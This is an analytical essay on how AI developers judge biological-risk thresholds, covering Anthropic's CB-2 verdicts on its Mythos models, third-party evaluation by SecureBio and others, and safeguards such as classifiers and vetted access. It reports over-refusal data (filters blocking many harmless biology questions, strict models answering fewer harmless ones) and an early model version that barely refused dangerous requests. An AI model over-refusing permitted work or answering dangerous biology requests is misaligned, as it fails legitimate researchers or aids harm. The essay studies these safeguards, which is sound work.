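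For CB-1, Anthropic relied on three automated tests and had defined a notable result for each. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the mark of 0.80. It scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. On the DNA design test, it met all five criteria for one target out of ten, and even low concern would have required meeting them for all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1.

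The document's opening summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed discussion explains that it is hard to be fully confident, and that Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold because it already treated less capable models that way. The difference matters little because the protections are in place either way.

The virology scores also show how easily the same model can fall above or below a numerical threshold. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. A legal threshold at 57% would have covered only Opus 5 before the update and only Mythos 5 after it, although neither model had changed. Anthropic is surely right that these differences are not meaningful.

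Anthropic had two automated tests for CB-2, and Mythos 5.1 reached a notable result on both. For the RNA test, Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of the 57 people who had taken it and another at the best person's score. The model's average passed the first mark for both designing and predicting sequences, and one of its eight attempts also beat the best person at prediction. In the virus shell test, Mythos 5.1 used only its own knowledge and outperformed a specialised biological model.

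Scores alone would therefore have made Mythos 5.1 a serious candidate for CB-2, but Anthropic based its verdict mainly on what happened when people worked with the model. No expert gave it the top uplift rating, which is for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. For the first time, Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try the exercise. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

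The tabletop exercise on crop disease suggests the opposite. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise both believe the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

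That is close to what CB-2 describes, since the generalists did nearly as well as people with the expertise they lacked. But a biologist with a doctorate in plant disease is not one of the few hundred leading specialists in the definition. The exercise also ended with a written plan, so it could not test whether either kind of team would have succeeded in practice. And no team worked without the model, so the gap between the two kinds of team may have been small even without it.

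Anthropic gave four weaknesses as its reasons for the verdict:

- The model combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely had an idea that reviewers considered new.
- It accepted whatever framing a user gave it, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misstated what a real paper had concluded.
- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and made plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

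Mythos 5 also had the first two weaknesses, and experts found the others when they red-teamed Mythos 5.1. Better prompts and supporting software reduced these weaknesses somewhat, but the model still lacked new ideas and had gaps in its knowledge.

These weaknesses are all sensible to look for, but some are stronger evidence against CB-2 than others. The team in Anthropic's definition has recent doctoral graduates and millions of dollars. If the team would notice a misquoted paper or a plan that needs twice its laboratory space, those mistakes would slow it down but not stop it. The lack of new ideas is stronger evidence, because the team would struggle to make up for it without the specialist it is trying to replace.

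### How much the evidence can bear

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2. They had two main criticisms of the evidence, and also objected that Anthropic reported no independent check of its conclusion about the model's biological capabilities.

One criticism is that the results depend heavily on a few people, such as the three chemistry experts whose ratings diverged widely. With panels this small, the finding that nobody gave the top rating is weaker than it sounds. If one in five qualified experts would rate a model as world-leading, there would still be about a 17% chance that a panel of eight included none of them. For a panel of 30, the chance would be about 0.1%.

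The other criticism is that Anthropic may not have got the model's best performance in the RNA test. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens from the newer model cost at most $40 in normal use, much less than a specialist would charge for an afternoon.

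Anthropic's own results give some support to the idea that models do better with more time and tokens. In a second version of the RNA test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The reports may account for much of the gain, so the result doesn't prove that more time and tokens alone would have helped.

The small number of experts is the more important of the two criticisms. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite its notable result in the RNA test, so a higher score would probably not have changed the verdict, but a second panel of experts might have.

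### The November model

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that the model did not reach CB-2, although the numbers rose, as they had with Mythos 5.1. In the new 16-hour exercise, 13 of the 16 participants working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria and 14 of the 16 working on rare earths told Anthropic that they could not have finished in time without the model. The highest-rated plan came from a team of experts in the subject, which suggests that expertise still helped.

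The weaknesses were familiar too. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

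Mowshowitz, who accepts the verdict, wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic has not published one. It says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a line. The admission is honest, and the lack of detail may be unavoidable while tests go out of date so quickly. But it means outsiders can compare each verdict only with earlier ones, and a series of small increases may never include one that looks large enough to change the verdict.

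### Below the line, or not shown to be above it

A developer can release a model without extra protections because it has good evidence that the model is below a threshold, or because it lacks good evidence that the model is above it. The two reasons can sound alike in a system card, but when the evidence is weak, only the second supports releasing the model without those protections.

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that AI multiplied success by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result would not let anyone show that the models crossed the threshold, because the true figure could easily be below 2. Nor would it let a developer show that they didn't cross it, because the true figure could be 2.5. The trial could answer the question only if the threshold were different,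 such as a tripling, which is above the whole range.

Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took on the burden of ruling out the risk. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons, so it applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3.

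The verdict on Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. Anthropic "determined" that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but much of the evidence is that reviewers looked for original ideas and expert judgement and didn't find enough of them. With so few reviewers, that is partly a failure to show that the model is above the threshold, though Anthropic's wording suggests a finding that it is below. Anthropic's cyber verdict on the same model had a similar basis, since the company had not yet seen it develop a new method of attack, but testers can easily keep looking in cyber.

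CB-2's structure makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about the decision on Mythos 5, argues that the two possible conclusions require unequal evidence. A company needs evidence that a model could support a weapons project from beginning to end before concluding that it has crossed the threshold, and no one can ethically test that. The company need only point to one missing or uncertain part to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, and can do so without any bad faith.

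The argument is right about the bias, but a missing part can be a good reason, because a project that needs ten things fails if the team can't get one of them. It would be a mistake, though, to treat an uncertain part as a missing one. A company could guard against this by stating, for each weakness, whether testers have shown that a capable team could not work around it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also leads to needless restrictions. Suppose a company releases ten models, two of which are above the threshold. Using its tests, the company can clear five of the eight harmless models and prove that one of the two dangerous models is dangerous. If it adds protections to every model it can't clear, it restricts five models, three of them needlessly. If it adds them only to models it can prove dangerous, it restricts one and releases the other dangerous model without extra protections.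 When the potential harm is on the scale of a pandemic, three needless restrictions seem reasonable, provided they are mild enough for ordinary biologists to keep working. The choice would be much closer if uncleared models were banned from release.

Anthropic put Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 but still gave them wider biological safeguards than it gave weaker models. This is sensible, but the published threshold did not require it.

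### Warning levels and overall judgements

The essay proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels below them. A company would commit in advance to warning levels based on results it can measure, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it. When a model reached one of these levels, the company would have to act or explain why it had not. The essay does not suggest specific levels, and its author claims no expertise in setting them.

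Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below the critical capability level, so that it notices when a model is getting close. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but stayed below the critical level, and that the company took precautions.

Warning levels would make decisions easier to predict. Mistakes would also matter less, because a company can respond to a warning with something milder than withholding the model. Suppose Anthropic had announced last summer that it would treat ten working days of saved time as a warning. Graders estimated that Claude Opus 5.5 saved 8.4 days and the newer Mythos 5.2 saved 15, so Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the warning. Anthropic could still have concluded that the model was below CB-2, but it would have had to explain why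 such an increase didn't matter.

Precise thresholds require precise measurements, which are rare in biology. In Anthropic's protocol trials, users of Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better than users of its successor. A warning threshold of six or fewer critical failures would have flagged the older model but not the newer one. Companies could reduce this problem by testing larger groups of users, or by requiring two different kinds of test to agree. They could also keep a warning in force for later models until they had good evidence that it no longer applied.

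Anthropic has moved towards judging overall risk. Its earlier policy tied each threshold to a fixed safety level with a set of required protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that policy pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards, but that other parts of the plan did not work out as hoped. Under the present policy, the company keeps the thresholds and publishes regular Risk Reports, which consider capabilities, likely attackers and safeguards together. It also recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely.

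An overall judgement can take into account factors that no threshold captures. For example, a model slightly below CB-2 with weak safeguards may well be more dangerous than one slightly above it with strong safeguards. The drawback is that a company can nearly always find an argument for releasing a model it wants to release. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

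Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' earlier frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A usable definition would give a probability and a scale of harm, such as a chance of less than one in 10,000 a year that a model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. No biological test comes close to measuring a chance that small, which may be why companies avoid such figures.

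Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises, not their conduct, which may be better than the promises suggest. Some of the policies have also changed since. Mowshowitz takes the thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a company to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model was technically below it but obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided well so far, but he would still like them to honour thresholds that turn out to be inconvenient, since that is the purpose of committing in advance.

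A regulator can't rely on developers' good judgement, because its rules must also work for a company that looks for excuses. The most useful rule for such a company is probably to treat a model that reaches a warning level as above the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. Congress could put that rule and a general description of the danger into law, so that a company couldn't reword them shortly before a difficult release. Officials would be better placed to set the warning levels, which would need revising every few months as tests go out of date.

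## Who should test, and how much should be published

Anthropic designed most of the tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, decided which scores were notable and judged whether its own model had reached CB-2. The judgement may well be right. But when the evidence comes from a few experts, the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it, and a company that sells its models has a reason to interpret it favourably.

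Governments could do the testing or check it, as could third-party evaluators, which are testing organizations that are neither developers nor governments. In a review, Brundage and many co-authors (2026) argue that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own consortium, accepts part of the case. It sees outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise, though only "where appropriate".

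### How the testers compare

| | Developer | Government body | Third-party evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but often needs outside biologists | Knows most about real attackers, but hires AI specialists slowly | Often specializes in one danger, such as biology |
| Access | Complete | Usually whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Independence | Profits from the release | Has no sales at stake, but has political aims | Needs developers for access and sometimes for money |
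| Secrecy | Chooses most of what it publishes | Can classify everything | Can publish, within limits agreed with the developer |
| Speed | Can start while the model is still in training | Up to 30 days under the June order | Often a few days or weeks |

Access matters most, because even the best biologists can learn little without a suitable version of the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 paper on evaluation infrastructure, cites earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Evaluators who embarrass a company may therefore have more trouble getting access to its next model, even if they never took the company's money.

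Money adds to the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, Anthropic had hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes that paying its own evaluator is not ideal and considers pooled or government funding better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

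If all developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no developer could punish a critical report by ending a contract. A developer could still refuse access next time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that the agreement between developer and evaluator set out access rights in advance, so that the developer can't narrow them once a review has begun. It also suggests rotating evaluators, because they may become less critical of people they have worked with for years.

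Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but there may be too few of them. In the collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman notes that the federal cyber benchmark appears to give third-party evaluators no role, and doubts that officials alone can keep up with the number of new models. Bearman wants the government to set access standards so that qualified outsiders can share the work. This would suit biology, where much of the testing experience is already outside government.

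### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment ran from 26 October to 13 November 2026. SecureBio produced preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI provided updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio's summary became public 15 days later, on 2 December.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate filters that block them. SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the filters off, an early version refused only about 2% of requests in one benchmark, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout.

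An ordinary user would therefore have got no help with these tasks even before the correction. The weakness still mattered because someone might get past the filters, or a developer might switch them off for vetted customers.

SecureBio could find the problem only because it had unusual access. OpenAI had provided several versions of the same model with different safeguards, including one with none, so SecureBio could examine each layer separately. A tester with only the finished product would have seen every request blocked and had no reason to suspect a problem. SecureBio could report something useful in four days because it already had a benchmark and results from earlier models to compare with.

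OpenAI has far more staff and computing power than SecureBio and had worked with the model for longer, yet it corrected the refusals only after outsiders reported them. This is good evidence that a second team with its own tests is worth having, even when the developer is competent and cooperative.

The evidence that the correction worked is more limited than it seems. SecureBio had a week to test the updated versions, and a model that refuses every request in one benchmark may still answer dangerous requests outside it.

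### What 18 days rule out

In 18 days, an evaluator can run existing benchmarks and have virologists question a model by hand, but it can't run a laboratory trial with novices. It would also struggle to design and validate a new test for an unexpected ability.

Short tests can also miss rare weaknesses. In April, SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week, and three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model. SecureBio reported that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it could not say whether they were robust.

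If an expert would find a weakness once in every 50 hours of work on average, they would miss it about 64% of the time in a 22-hour assessment. They would miss it about 23% of the time in 74 hours, which is how long Trajectory Labs spent on Claude Fable 5.1. A short assessment that finds a problem is therefore much more informative than one that finds nothing.

The schedule also left little time to act on problems found late in testing. If the final report on GPT-6.2 Astra had described a serious new problem, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it or postpone the launch.

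Bearman favours longer access before release. Developers could avoid some of the resulting delay to release by letting evaluators in sooner. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would open its models to outsiders earlier in development. Anthropic has gone further with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators in that position could start a long study before the company had set a release date, although METR would need biologists to test biological capabilities.

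OpenAI's quick response to SecureBio may not be typical. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, covering many kinds of risk. Of the 179 findings from outside evaluators that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no public company response that was specific and proportionate.

Companies may have quietly fixed some of the problems raised in that 86% of warnings, since the study counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and connected it with the finding. SecureBio's own account of the GPT-6.2 Astra correction would not meet that standard. But outsiders need to know which problems a company has fixed to judge whether outside testing works.

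### The missing assessment of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess several risks, including the danger of a model acting on its own, but it published no comparable outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. The outside reviewers who accepted the CB-2 verdict still called this omission highly concerning.

Their complaint is persuasive because the verdict was based largely on experts' opinions of unpublished scenarios, which outsiders can't recheck as they could an automated test. A second opinion is more valuable because Anthropic itself was unsure of the verdict.

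At minimum, the reviewers want an assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This takes much less time than a new set of tests, because the assessor reads what the experts wrote instead of recruiting more experts. The assessor would catch a biased reading of the evidence but not a badly designed study, since they would still depend on the data Anthropic chose to collect.

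Anthropic may have had an outside check that it didn't disclose. In October, it named SecureBio among the evaluators it works with, which partly answers the complaint. Readers still need to see an assessment of a particular model before they can give the company much credit for outside testing.

### Separating the standard from the decision

A government that took over the testing could create a similar conflict of roles. The director of the NSA already has both roles, helping to set the cyber standard and then applying it. Mingyan Liu warns in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake.

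Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, with federal agencies still making the final decision. Outside institutions run these centres for the government. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that another step takes time and resources but considers this manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

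The principle also applies to biology, where it is probably more important because a verdict may depend on a small panel of experts. If one panel has a 17% chance of missing a minority view, two independent panels of the same size have about a 3% chance of both missing it.

Testing for biological capabilities would need different federally funded centres from the ones Liu names. One example is the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has long worked on biosecurity.

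An assessor that is independent of developers may still depend on the government. The centres Liu names work for the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be checking part of their main customer. A biological assessor could disagree more easily if it answered to a different department from the official making the decision.

Time is the main obstacle. An assessor who had to repeat every biological test would not finish within 30 days, and a panel of leading specialists is hard to assemble twice. It would be more realistic for the assessor to review the developer's evidence and repeat only the most important tests.

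### Publishing enough to be checked

To check a biological test properly, a reader would want the questions, the model's answers and the graders' reasons. Some of that material could help someone cause the harm that the test is about. Publishing it can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, except for dangerous test content, details of how testers got past safeguards, and a large share of the test questions. It also recommends sharing different amounts with different audiences. Developers may need a full description of a weakness to fix it, and trusted bodies such as government institutes can see sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough to understand the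 result.

The public version can still be informative without helping an attacker. An evaluator can explain how it built and validated a set of questions without printing them, and can describe the model's settings and the uncertainty in its score. In the Canadian example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Given that range, another model's score of 87% would be only weak evidence that it is more capable.

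Companies have left out a lot of information of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the proposed reporting standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The companies described broadly similar kinds of test, so the danger of publishing details can't explain all of the difference in how much they disclosed.

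Regulators also have trouble comparing one company's results with another's, because methods, comparison groups and formats differ. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, finds that European rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Sending regulators more pages in confidence would not make the results easier to compare.

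The federal cyber benchmark is at the other extreme, since both the tests and the threshold are secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok points out that the government assesses drugs and vehicles using a combination of some published criteria and records that courts or independent experts can later review. Hickok also cites news that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

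Officials who test models for biological capabilities would have good reason to keep their questions secret, but much less reason to hide their criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish descriptions of the biological abilities that worry them, and those descriptions contain no instructions. Officials could publish their criteria too and keep the test questions classified.

### The AEF-1 standard

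Evaluators have tried to settle some of these questions themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped to write it. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard:

- It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and says so publicly if its access was too limited.
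- It discloses any funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. Some companies pay the costs of an assessment.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public report.
- It withholds dangerous material and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.
- It shows the developer the report before publication. The developer can point out confidential business information but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.

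The statement about omissions is a clever compromise. Readers can't inspect the hidden evidence, but they learn whether it would change the conclusion. They have to trust the evaluator on this, which is easier if the evaluator has no stake in the release and has published unwelcome findings before.

To protect its tests, SecureBio keeps one set of questions entirely private and compares scores on it with scores on the questions it uses more widely. If a model scored 70% on the wider set and 50% on the private one, SecureBio would suspect that the wider set had leaked. It also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the private questions are any good.

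AEF-1 binds evaluators but not developers, so a developer that refuses access doesn't violate it, and the most an evaluator can do is say that its access was inadequate. Evaluators also mostly judge their own compliance. SecureBio, for example, reviewed its own work against the standard in its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra. Despite these limits, the standard is more specific than most of what developers have promised about outside testing.

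The hardest disputes are likely to be over redactions. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require METR to remove material in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. Under OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, developers get time to fix a problem before publication and can request redactions. Both arrangements have legitimate uses, since describing an uncorrected weakness in biological safeguards could do real harm, and evaluators will sometimes come across trade secrets.

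A developer could also use the same powers to keep an embarrassing finding from the public. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company could advertise that independent experts had examined its model while readers never saw the experts' main reservation. AEF-1's ban on removing unfavourable results addresses this problem, but it works only if the developer doesn't make the final decision about what counts as confidential.

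## What should follow when a model crosses a threshold

An outside assessor can confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Developers' published responses range from monitoring how people use the model to not releasing it. Stricter responses place a greater burden on legitimate users, so they are justified only if they prevent misuse that a milder response would miss.

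### Four kinds of response

| Response | What an ordinary biologist notices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Little, though the company keeps records of what they ask | Anthropic, which by default keeps 30 days of records for its most capable models |
| Filters | The model declines some questions, or a weaker model answers them | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Vetted access | They have to apply before they can use the model's full abilities | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program; OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
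| Delayed or withheld release | They can't use the model | Claude Mythos Preview, though mainly because of hacking |

Monitoring lets a developer respond to misuse after it happens. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Anthropic needs records to do this, but its agreements with some business customers mean it stores none. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage even for business customers, partly because some misuse shows up only across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated checks run on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

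Filters work during the conversation. They use a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the request or the answer and stops it if it looks dangerous. Google seems to have added such a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro last summer. Marshall and colleagues found that the share of refusals on a set of dangerous questions rose from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July. A filter outside the model accounted for none of the refusals in May and nearly all of them in July.

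Vetted access lets approved users past the filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Developers can also use vetted access to give defenders a head start. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI would sponsor outside developers who use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for pandemic preparedness, and open the model to selected American and allied government partners. This is the closest equivalent in biology to the early access that the June order offers trusted partners in cyber.

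Withholding a model is the strictest response. Anthropic considered a delay for Fable 5 and decided against it.

### The blocks on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When someone asked about biology or chemistry, Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

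Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it went further because it was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It chose to release the model sooner and accept the burden on biologists rather than wait for a more precise filter. It later estimated that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

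That drawback hardly shows in Anthropic's early figures, which put sessions without any fallback at more than 95%. If 2% of sessions are about biology and the filter catches all of them, 98% of sessions still run normally, but the model is useless to a biologist.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers soon after the launch. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, users reported that the filters caught harmless requests and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

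On 7 August, about five weeks after Fable 5 returned from its export-control suspension, Anthropic loosened the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology.

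The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would stay on the weaker Opus models for now. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. By November, organizations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, while Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2.

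The 85% drop in fallbacks is good news for users, but it doesn't measure the filter's mistakes. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one stops 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't report in its announcement how many it misses.

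### Why filters stop so many harmless questions

When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter produces many false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks. Suppose people ask a million biology questions and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Even if the wrongful blocks are cut by 85%, the filter will stop about 80 harmless questions for every dangerous one. A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who asked, and Anthropic's usage policy states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

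Better engineering can only partly solve this, because useful and dangerous biology often involve the same knowledge. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom. A pharmacologist and someone with worse intentions might ask about either in the same words, and people who know what they are doing don't announce a plan to hurt anyone.

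Anthropic therefore blocks some questions it considers very likely harmless, because they are close to dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin. The August change narrowed the margin but did not remove it.

### What BioTIER measures

A refusal benchmark can show whether a developer has drawn the line in a sensible place. BioTIER, from SecureBio, measures both kinds of mistake. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three groups:

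- 249 questions about the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for all general users
- 149 questions about research with notable potential for misuse, which models should answer only for vetted scientists
- 144 questions about ordinary biology, or about general and widely known aspects of risky subjects, which models should always answer

The three groups correspond fairly well to different responses. A developer could filter the first group for nearly everyone, limit the second to vetted users, and leave the third unrestricted.

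Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. Refusal rates on the first two groups of questions combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8, which initially received the questions that Fable's filter blocked, refused about 95%. It would therefore usually have refused a dangerous question that the filter blocked in June.

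Models that were strict about dangerous questions also answered fewer harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, whereas most models answered more than 98%. But a developer can sometimes make a model stricter with little effect on its answers to harmless questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points, the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points.

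Two other findings matter for rules about safeguards. First, safeguards can change after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first test. Gemini had become much stricter, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had become laxer by 15 and 12 points, and only Opus 4.8 had stayed the same. A regulator who checked safeguards only on release day would have had outdated results for three of the four models by midsummer. Second, most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous theme, which the researchers do not name.

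BioTIER uses direct questions, with no attempts to get past a refusal, so a high score doesn't show that safeguards would hold against a determined user. It also counts any answer to a dangerous question as a failure, correct or not, so a weak model that gives a confused reply scores as badly as a strong model that gives a useful one.

Permissive models limit how much one company's strictness can achieve. Only ten of the 398 dangerous questions drew consistent refusals from every model. If a permissive model can answer a question well, people can get the answer there even if a filter blocks it on Fable. The filter is useful for whatever Fable can do that the permissive models can't, which is presumably why Anthropic blocked more biology on its strongest model than on weaker ones.

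### Five cases from real use

Tests show what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, but not whether such people are using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described five cases of scientists who had used Claude for biological research that might also support weapons development. Anthropic believes no AI company had published such evidence before.

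All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, who had hidden their locations. None used Fable or Mythos. Claude's help ranged from editing to drafting a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In one case it also alerted other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

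News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had found. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", while Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* referred more carefully to research that could help with such weapons. Anthropic's own account supports the more careful version, since it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced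 situation".

The bans don't settle the matter either. In two of the five cases, Anthropic says it banned the user for being in an unsupported region, which would have been a violation whatever the research was about.

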